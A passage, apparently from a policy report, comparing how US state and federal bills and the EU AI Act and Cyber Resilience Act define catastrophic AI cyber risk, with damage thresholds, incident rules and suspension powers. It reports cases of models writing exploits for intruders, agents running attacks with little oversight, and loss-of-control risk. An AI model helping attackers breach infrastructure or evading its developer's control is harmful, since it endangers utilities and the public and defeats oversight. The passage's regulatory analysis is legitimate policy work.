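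China's draft would leave foreigners broadly free to use Chinese models through websites and cloud platforms, the kind of access the American letter cut off. It would control transfers that let a foreign company run or reproduce a model independently. This would protect Chinese technology from foreign competitors, but attackers may not need their own copy of a model if they can rent access to it. The draft also excludes technology that its developers have already made public, and provides for automatic licences for some open-source exports. It would therefore not restrict the published weights of Kimi K3 or of the DeepSeek models that criminals ran through ARTEX.

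## US frontier AI laws and bills: catastrophe as the threshold

When the Commerce Department cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it did not state how much harm it feared. State legislators and members of Congress, by contrast, have mostly set numerical thresholds, in deaths and serious injuries or in dollars of damage. California's law, the main one of this kind now in force, probably does not apply when a model writes an exploit for a human attacker. A leading bill in Congress would cover that case. But both count only the damage from a "single incident" and neither defines the term, so it is unclear whether damage from an attack on many small targets would be added together.

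### SB 1047: $500 million in attacks on critical infrastructure

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill aimed to prevent several "critical harms", including mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such harm counted whether the model carried out the attacks itself or gave a human attacker precise instructions, such as how to stop a waterworks' pumps.

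The bill would have applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required their developers to be able to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The Frenos study later lent his argument some support, since an open-weight model outdid three supposedly more advanced ones at planning attacks.

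### SB 53: more than 50 people or more than $1 billion

A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it is concerned with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

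- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These figures are far below those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the definition that contains them no longer mentions critical infrastructure. A model that stole more than a billion dollars from a cryptocurrency exchange could qualify, whereas an attack that left a town without water for a week would not, unless it seriously injured enough people or destroyed enough property.

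### Does SB 53 cover a model that writes exploits for someone else?

On a plain reading, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover an attack in which a person asks a model for an exploit for a waterworks' gateway, tests it and uses it, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. The definition covers cyberattacks only when the model itself carries them out, and here a person supervised the work and broke in. It covers assistance only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model also hasn't evaded anyone's control, since it did what its user asked.

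That is a serious gap. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly because it was so good at writing exploits on request. SB 1047 would have covered at least some of that help with exploits, as precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

Agents that run whole attacks are harder to classify. The hacker who broke into more than 100 companies chose to launch the attacks but gave the agents only brief instructions, and apparently nobody supervised the individual steps. A court could reasonably find that these attacks lacked meaningful human oversight. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people stepped in at a few decision points, and a court might well consider that meaningful oversight.

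The gap may be smaller in practice, because a model that writes good exploits can often run attacks too, and its developer has to assess that risk. But a developer could comply with SB 53 by assessing only autonomous attacks. It would not have to run an experiment like Anthropic's Firefox test, which measured whether a model could write working exploits on request.

### What developers must do

Training compute and revenue trigger the main duties in SB 53, while the harm figure determines which dangers the company has to address. A frontier model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework has to explain the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, but the developer sets them. The developer could use a detailed definition like OpenAI's "Critical" level or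 a much vaguer one.

Developers also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised counts as such an incident, but theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to stop a release.

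A duty to publish a framework can also produce paperwork that has little to do with the company's real decisions. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and so has one document for the law and another "for real". This suggests that a regulator who reads only the legal filing may learn little about how the company decides whether to release a model, though it does not show that Anthropic broke the law.

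New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. It did not mention cyberattacks separately, but covered crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. Later amendments brought the text largely into line with California's. Unlike California, New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register with the state.

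Illinois has a related statute, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets of a federal bill that would override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

### The FRONTIER Act and the "cyber weapon"

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They had circulated a broader draft in June. It covered models that helped develop weapons of mass destruction and models that conducted cyberattacks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July text of the FRONTIER Act also covers help with a cyber weapon.

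The bill keeps California's figures and its single-incident condition. It also counts an incident in which a model gives help "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a cyber weapon. Because this wording does not require the model to act alone, it could cover an attacker who asks the model for an exploit, checks it and uses it.

How much the bill covers depends on the meaning of "cyber weapon", which it does not define. An exploit that lets an attacker stop pumps at dozens of waterworks seems to qualify. It is less clear whether the term includes a demonstration exploit that a researcher sends to the gateway's manufacturer, or a harness such as ARTEX, which companies can also use to test their own networks. Treaties and criminal statutes define chemical weapons, but cyber weapons have no comparably settled legal definition. Congress could adapt the export rules' definition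 of intrusion software, which at least describes what the code must do.

The FRONTIER Act excludes information that a model provides if the public can get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Claude's list of factory-set passwords in the Monterrey case would probably fall under this exclusion if the passwords were in published manuals, but an exploit for an unpublished zero-day would not. An exploit built from a published patch is harder to classify, because anyone can compare the old and new software, but the public does not have the information in substantially similar form until someone publishes an exploit.

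The words "other than a foundation model" would also have mattered in the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic argued that other companies' models could reproduce the demonstration that had alarmed the government, but under this exclusion the comparison would not help, because those models are foundation models too. The cyber-weapon wording separately requires that the help not be publicly available, and it does not exclude other models as a source. A developer could therefore argue that anything a free open-weight model can write is publicly available, and the bill does not resolve the conflict between the two provisions.

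It also excludes harm caused by a frontier model in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". This exclusion could be hard to apply to a group like CyberCartel, whose system combined several models with attack code written in advance. If the prepared code did the damage, Claude's developer would have a good defence. If Claude had found the flaw and another model had written the exploit, each developer could argue that the other's model made the material contribution. Investigators could settle the dispute only with detailed records from the attack system.

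The bill also imposes no duties on developers of models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however good those models are at writing exploits. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department, who would administer the bill, could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may need less computation, and the under secretary could not extend the bill to cover them.

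The duties increase with a developer's size. All developers of frontier models must publish a report with each new model and notify the department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count as incidents even if nobody is hurt, which is stricter than SB 53. Developers that, over the past three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development must also have a framework and a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether their precautions are good enough.

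The outside organisation has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For a model with strong cyber skills, that would mean weighing the flaws that defenders repair against the attacks that criminals might carry out. Mosk's study of Glasswing shows how uncertain even the benefit to defenders is.

### An emergency power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which makes a forecast of harm the legal trigger. Such an order could stop training and internal use as well as release.

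The word "imminent" may limit the secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster. Read literally, the definition would require the secretary to show only that the risk exists now, not that an attack is about to happen. A powerful exploit-writing model with weak safeguards could meet that test on the day of its release. A judge might read "imminent" closer to its ordinary meaning, but Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring evidence of harm within a set period.

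The secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order expires within 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days, and the secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show adequate evidence. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

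Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order had followed, except on constitutional claims. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar suspension could end without any court ruling on whether the evidence justified it. Anthropic would still have received more than it did in June, because the secretary would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the order, and send Congress a copy within three days.

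The bill would also make this power the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That seems intended to prevent improvised orders like the June letter. But the letter relied on the danger that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the restriction was not based on catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

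An order would cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would be of little use against weights the developer has already published. The order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with the developer, but not a criminal who merely had a copy of the model.

Trahan was rewriting the bill in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal rules. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. None of the reported changes would define a cyber weapon or a single incident.

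Her prospects are better in the next Congress because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats could push an AI bill through but may face a cold response from the White House. Any bill that has not passed by early January will have to be reintroduced.

### Anthropic's draft bill

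Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would make it harder for the government to stop a model. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the government could act only against a foreseeable catastrophe in the near future that meets the same minimum figures as in SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

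| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Anthropic's draft, power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off? | Training compute, and revenue for the main duties | An imminent catastrophic risk | A near-term risk of catastrophe from listed causes |
| Who measures it? | The developer | The commerce secretary | The Commerce Department, then a judge |
| What follows? | A published framework and reports | Suspension or restriction, at first for up to 45 days | A court order that halts the model |
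| Who is exempt? | Models below 10²⁶ operations; smaller firms from most duties | Models below 10²⁶ operations | All but the largest developers |

Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a court order, since the department shut down its two best models without one. But the idea also has merit, because a judge can test the government's evidence and has less reason to favour a competitor. However, a court order takes time, and the judge may lack the technical knowledge to decide whether a bypass of a model's safeguards is serious. A fair compromise might be to let the secretary act at once but require a judge's approval within a few days.

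The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Baker Botts notes that the draft borrows language from California's laws. If that language includes SB 53's cyber wording, a model that wrote exploits for human attackers might fall outside Anthropic's version too.

### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

In June, Amodei called for compulsory testing on cyber and other serious risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) goes further. It proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety.

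The last proposal would let the government act on a test result, whereas the draft bill requires it to predict a catastrophe. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes a power for regulators to block the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. A threshold could be, for example, that a model writes working exploits for fully updated industrial controllers. Amodei's outline leaves the thresholds open, so legislators would still have to decide which tests to use and how many successes to require.

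Government agencies or licensed outside testers would run the compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That would remove a weakness of SB 53, which leaves each company to assess its own models. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they follow the new rules. A utility that lost $20 million in an AI-assisted attack could then sue a careless developer without showing that the attack was a catastrophe.

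His position on state law seems to have moved as well. The draft would override some state rules, but in the essay he calls for a federal minimum that would leave states free to go further in most areas. Gupta adds in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a more capable successor. This rule addresses AI self-improvement and would not stop anyone from using an existing model to write exploits.

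Critics of Amodei's proposals came from opposite directions. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative *National Review*, describes him as asking Washington to impose his own rules on all frontier companies and reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, safety experts said the proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar promoted a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders had written to ban "superintelligent" AI altogether. thezvi supports most of the proposals but doubts that compulsory testing will have much effect, because the major companies already test their models and the outline does not explain what would make the tests meaningful.

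### The Latta amendment: control over critical infrastructure

In June 2026 Representative Latta of Ohio offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which contains the wording that best fits an attack on a waterworks. The amendment would protect AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about certain security risks or agree to delay a model because of them, but it would not restrict any model. Without such protection, competitors who agree to hold back a product risk a charge of collusion.

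One listed risk is that AI could substantially facilitate an "offensive cyber weapon". Another is that AI could disrupt critical infrastructure or cause a "loss of operational control" over it, if this is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. An intruder's takeover of a large city's pumps would fit that description even if no one had been hurt. The amendment sets no minimum number of victims or dollar figure, and it does not require a single incident or an autonomous model.

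A loose definition is less of a problem here than it would be in a ban, because the amendment only permits companies to cooperate. They would have to notify the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission before a joint delay, and prove in any lawsuit that they had acted in good faith. If legislators used the same wording in a law to suspend models, they would have to define "significant impact" more precisely. But "loss of operational control" would be useful in any of these laws, since investigators can establish fairly objectively whether an operator still controlled its equipment.

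### One incident or a hundred?

Suppose attackers use the same exploit against 100 water utilities over three weeks, causing $20 million in damage at each. The total is $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. But if each break-in counts as a separate incident, each reaches only 2% of the threshold.

SB 1047 would have avoided this problem because its cyber wording covered a "series of cyberattacks". Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, lawyers could argue that the attacks were either one incident or 100. The utilities have different owners and were attacked on different days, which suggests 100 incidents. But one group attacked them all with the same exploit as part of one plan.

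Both texts require the damage to arise from a single incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, so what counts as one incident seems to depend on what the model did, not on the number of victims. If a model wrote one exploit that the attackers reused everywhere, all $2 billion arguably came from that one act of help. This argument works well for the FRONTIER Act's cyber-weapon wording. It is weaker if the model itself attacked each utility, because both texts refer to conduct that is "a cyberattack", and the model would have carried out 100 of them. The texts could therefore treat a model that wrote one exploit more strictly than a model that ran the whole campaign, which is very unlikely to be the intention.

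This kind of ambiguity put billions of dollars at stake in insurance litigation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disputed whether the two plane strikes were one "occurrence" or two. In 2004, juries reached different answers for different insurers. The insurers that owed for one occurrence were those whose policies defined the term to include a series of similar causes.

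Legislators could borrow that solution and add up the damage from all attacks that use the same exploit or belong to the same operation. They would also need a time limit, since criminals may reuse an exploit for years.

The kind of damage also matters, because the FRONTIER Act counts damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, but not a fall in share prices. Broken pumps and erased control software should count, but overtime, water deliveries by lorry and unpaid bills may not. If only half of each utility's $20 million was damage to property, the total would be exactly $1 billion, which would not meet the threshold of more than $1 billion.

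| Text | Cyber wording | Minimum damage | Would the attacks on 100 utilities count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Attacks on critical infrastructure by a model or with its precise instructions | $500 million | Yes |
| SB 53; the amended RAISE Act is similar | Attack by a model without meaningful human oversight | Over $1 billion in a single incident | Only if they are one incident and the model acted on its own |
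| FRONTIER Act | As in SB 53, or non-public help with a cyber weapon | Over $1 billion in a single incident | Only if they are one incident |
| Anthropic's draft | Risk from a cyberattack | Over $1 billion | Possibly, depending on how much of California's wording it copies |
| Latta amendment | Offensive cyber weapon, or disruption of critical infrastructure | None | Yes |

All of these laws and bills cover risks as well as past damage, so an official would ideally ask the question before the attack. The official would have to predict whether a model could contribute to such a campaign and whether a court would add the losses together.

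### How high should the threshold be?

A high threshold keeps the law's purpose clear. Legislators who disagree about most AI rules can agree that nobody should release a product likely to kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. Combined with the limits on compute and revenue, the threshold also spares universities, small companies and the makers of ordinary security tools. A definite figure also limits officials' discretion. If the threshold had applied to the June letter, the Commerce Department would have had to explain how a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could lead to damage on that scale.

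The main objection to a catastrophe threshold is that the evidence may arrive only once a catastrophe has happened. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed involved widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on French supermarket refrigerators probably fell far short of the threshold too. A regulator who waited for a case above the threshold would not have acted on any of the AI-assisted attacks of 2025 and 2026.

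A regulator who acts earlier needs a forecast, and experts' forecasts can differ by a factor of ten or more. Suppose one panel estimates a 0.5% chance that a model will contribute to a $2 billion attack within a year, and another estimates 5%. The expected damage is $10 million using the lower estimate and $100 million using the higher one. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act sets a probability at which a risk becomes "material", so a developer could rely on the lower estimate and a regulator on the higher one.

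The objection to the billion-dollar test is strongest for light duties such as reporting. Reporting an attack takes a developer very little effort, and regulators need reports of smaller attacks to improve their forecasts. A demanding test is justified for suspending a model, which can disrupt thousands of businesses. A better law would require developers to report any confirmed case in which their model helped an intruder gain control of critical infrastructure, whatever the damage, and reserve the billion-dollar test for emergency orders. EU law already treats a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident without setting a minimum cost.

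## The European Union: cyber offence as a systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires developers of very powerful general-purpose models to assess before release whether a model could help someone carry out a large cyberattack. A voluntary code of practice explains how to fulfil this duty. The code names exploit generation and covers help for human attackers, which California's SB 53 largely leaves out. But developers still decide how much risk is too much, and the code applies to model developers but not to people who build hacking tools around the models.

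### From the preamble to a duty

The Act first mentions cyberattacks in its preamble, where Recital 110 lists dangers that general-purpose models could pose to society as a whole. These include "offensive cyber capabilities", with "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" as examples, and the capacity to "interfere with critical infrastructure". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty.

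The binding text of the AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which Article 3 defines as a risk specific to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to public health, security or society. Article 51 presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

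The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, but only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress has no such route for a small model that is unusually good at writing exploits. However, the rules on models in the EU's AI Act cover only those with "significant generality", so a small model that can only write exploits may fall outside them.

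Defining the risk relative to the best models could also exclude weaker models that can still carry out attacks. The experts who led the code's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier. That would keep the work manageable, but it could leave out a model like Kimi K3, which took over AISI's weakly defended test network despite being well behind the best American models.

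Article 55 gives the provider, the company that puts such a model on the market, four duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating its systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. Because these duties are general, the Commission had independent experts draft the Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Providers may rely on the Code to show that they comply. According to the text of Article 55 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider that relies on neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission that its own method of complying is adequate.

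### Tiers, tests and the decision to release

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. Cyber offence means enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model adds to this risk if it makes attacks much easier to begin or much more damaging, for example through "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling".

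"Operational use" matters for the waterworks because it can cover a model that gets in with a stolen password and never exploits a software flaw. A provider could object that a break-in at one utility is neither large-scale nor sophisticated, but Claude arguably made the Monterrey attack easier to begin by pointing the intruder towards the pumps.

For each of the four risks, the provider must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For cyber offence, the first tier might be completing The Last Ones in at least 10 of 100 attempts, and the second might be writing a working exploit for a fully updated industrial controller.

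OpenAI's published levels would need work to meet this standard. The company gave no pass mark when it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its highest level. If OpenAI used those levels as its tiers, it would have to add one above Critical. The Code also asks providers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. Two models solved Zero Energy in the year AISI had expected none to.

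The rules on testing deal with several of the problems that make cyber results hard to use in law:

- *Harness.* Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, with comparable tools and prompting. If criminals connect a model to something like ARTEX, a test in a bare chat window is not enough.
- *Safeguards.* Testers must have adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must separately test how well the safeguards resist attack.
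- *Luck.* Results must be reproducible and scientifically rigorous. The Code gives large enough samples and measures of statistical significance as examples, so ten attempts at one range might not suffice.
- *Time and independence.* The Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most tests. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the provider has looked early and found nobody qualified.

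The provider then compares the results with its tiers, adds a safety margin for errors and for safeguards that may fail, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider must not proceed and has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, improve the safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

This is stricter than SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework but sets no comparable standard for the tests. However, the Code does not specify how much cyber risk is acceptable, so one provider could stop at the first tier in the example above while another continued past the second, and both could write a justification.

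The provider does not need approval to release the model, but it must send its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The US government cut off Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, so in a similar case the full report could arrive long after the dispute had started.

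The Code exempts providers from its security rules for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. This exemption will matter more as open-weight models improve. It is sensible for general ability, since a thief could download a more capable model instead. It is riskier if the less capable model is better at hacking, as the Frenos results suggest can happen.

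### When an attack has to be reported

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms. One is "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". The others are death or serious injury, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. The Act uses the definition of critical infrastructure from the EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities. That definition covers what is necessary to provide an essential service.

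The Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to trigger the duty to report. The first report must describe the chain of events, and later reports must explain any safeguards that failed.

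"Irreversible" is the least clear word in the definition. If attackers stop the town's pumps for three days and engineers then restart them, the disruption is serious but arguably not irreversible. The case for calling it irreversible would be stronger if the pumps had burnt out. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 ties "serious" to an imminent threat, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). But the law firm Freshfields notes that the draft applies only to high-risk AI systems, a different class, and not to reports by providers of systemic-risk models.

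It is also unclear whether a model that helps a criminal has "malfunctioned", since it may have done what its user asked. The Code largely avoids this question because its test is whether the model's involvement led to the harm. Because the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, a provider might have to report a breach of a utility's office network even if the pumps kept running.

But the provider first has to find out, which is hardest for makers of open-weight models because they have no usage records to search. Signatories to the Code are also expected to follow police reports, news and incident databases, but those sources seldom identify the model.

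### High-risk AI runs the waterworks

The Act also has a separate category of "high-risk" systems that includes some AI used in critical infrastructure, which causes a good deal of confusion. The category covers AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, operating critical digital infrastructure, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. For example, it would cover software that shuts a waterworks' chlorine valve when a sensor detects an overdose. A model that can break into the waterworks and open the valve does not fall into this category, however dangerous it is.

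The two categories also have different timetables. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, postponed many duties for high-risk systems. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025.

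### Research prototypes and penetration-testing agents

The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 of the Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research and AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A university that trains an exploit-writing model for an experiment therefore has no duties under these rules.

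A company cannot keep the exemption just by calling its model a preview. Article 3 counts a model as on the market once a company supplies it for use in the EU as part of its business, even free of charge. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, but giving it to a European company under Project Glasswing would probably have put it on the market. Once a model is headed for the market, the Code's duties also cover its development. A model that never leaves the developer's laboratory is a harder case, because the definition seems to exclude it even though it is just as able to attack other networks.

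Penetration-testing agents such as ARTEX fall into a different gap because the Code applies to models, and ARTEX is software around a model. Its developer would have no duty to assess cyber offence, and tools for attacking networks are not on the high-risk list either. The model's provider does have to consider how such software might increase the danger, but it may not know which tools exist. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, duties can shift to someone who modifies a model, depending on how much they change and how far they control the result, but connecting a model to an agent does not change the model.

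Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, explain why these agents deserve more attention than older testing tools. A conventional tool performs a known set of actions on a chosen target and needs a skilled user, whereas almost anyone can operate an agent, and its actions and the damage they may do are hard to predict. If a model can sabotage critical infrastructure, they propose that researchers test it only in isolation and not publish it. They also point out that requiring a person to approve each step prevents accidents but not crime, because a criminal will approve the attack.

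*Risk without borders*, a study of the AI Act by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, finds that the Act covers malicious use unevenly. Penetration-testing agents are a good example, because the EU regulates the model that supplies the hacking ability but leaves the agent software that directs the model to export controls and criminal law. Regulating the agents directly would be difficult, since companies use the same software to test their own networks.

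### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, including about security practices, since protecting the model is one of the four duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

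Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

These powers let a public body check a developer's claims and act on what it finds without waiting for an attack, which SB 53 does not. They do little about model weights already published. The Commission also needs staff who can do the checking. In 2025, the experts who led the Code's drafting called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, at salaries high enough to attract technical specialists. They worried that nobody in the office was responsible for tracking new developments. AI systems' cyber abilities have since improved so quickly that a regulator without such staff would depend largely on the provider's own tests.

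### The Cyber Resilience Act: reporting flaws that attackers use

The AI Act can delay a dangerous model, but attackers will get capable models eventually, and the waterworks' gateway will still have flaws. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the gateway, along with other hardware and software products that connect to devices or networks. From 11 December 2027, when most of the Act starts to apply, manufacturers must assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and supply fixes without delay for a declared support period.

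The reporting duty started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an "actively exploited vulnerability" in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, through a platform run by ENISA. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The trigger is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. A manufacturer that uses an AI model to find a thousand flaws and fixes them before anyone exploits them normally has nothing to report.

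Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that AI nevertheless undermines this law. He says the law makes four assumptions: that finding flaws takes scarce human skill, that a manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, that exploitation is rare enough to notice, and that repairs keep up with discovery. He thinks the law can survive if the first assumption fails, because manufacturers can prioritize repairing the most dangerous flaws and document their reasons. But he thinks the failure of the other three breaks it.

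A pump controller could pass its assessment in December 2027, and a week later an attacker's AI could find a flaw in it for about $100. The controller would then be exploitable, but the law would not require a new assessment, because it requires one only after a "substantial modification" and nobody has changed the controller. Mayoral-Vilches also cites data on 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits, in which the median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025.

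His evidence on AI is out of date, and newer results, if anything, strengthen his case. He cites the old 13% score on CVE-Bench and predicts that such scores will rise before the end of 2027, but they already have. The figures on speed are weaker evidence than they seem, because they include only flaws for which somebody wrote an exploit. They measure how fast attackers move when they do attack, but not how often they attack.

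Exploited flaws remain few. Mosk's figures for the Glasswing firms suggest, very roughly, that a manufacturer whose disclosures rose from 100 to 220 flaws a year after the launch of Mythos Preview would have had about two exploited flaws to report each year before the launch and one or two after it. The increase in discoveries creates much more work for the people who write fixes than for those who file reports.

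Deciding which flaws are "exploited" may be harder than counting them. In the days after the PHP flaws became public, reports conflicted on how many attacks had succeeded. A manufacturer in that position would have 24 hours to decide whether it had reliable evidence of exploitation. The Commission could clarify whether attempts on decoy systems count as exploitation.

Manufacturers must sell products without "known" exploitable flaws, so a company that scans its code thoroughly with AI will have more to repair before it can sell than one that barely looks. The law also requires regular testing, which limits the advantage of not looking, but regulators will have to decide when failing to use an available AI tool makes that testing inadequate.

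Mayoral-Vilches wants to replace the one-off assessment with continuous defence by AI agents. In his firm's controlled tests, such an agent cut an attacker's success rate from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. His firm makes the product, so others should repeat the tests before legislators rely on them. He also understates existing law, which requires manufacturers to keep repairing flaws after the sale, throughout the support period. The larger weakness for a waterworks is that the manufacturer's duty ends with supplying the fix, which someone still has to install.

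### What utilities, hospitals and banks have to do

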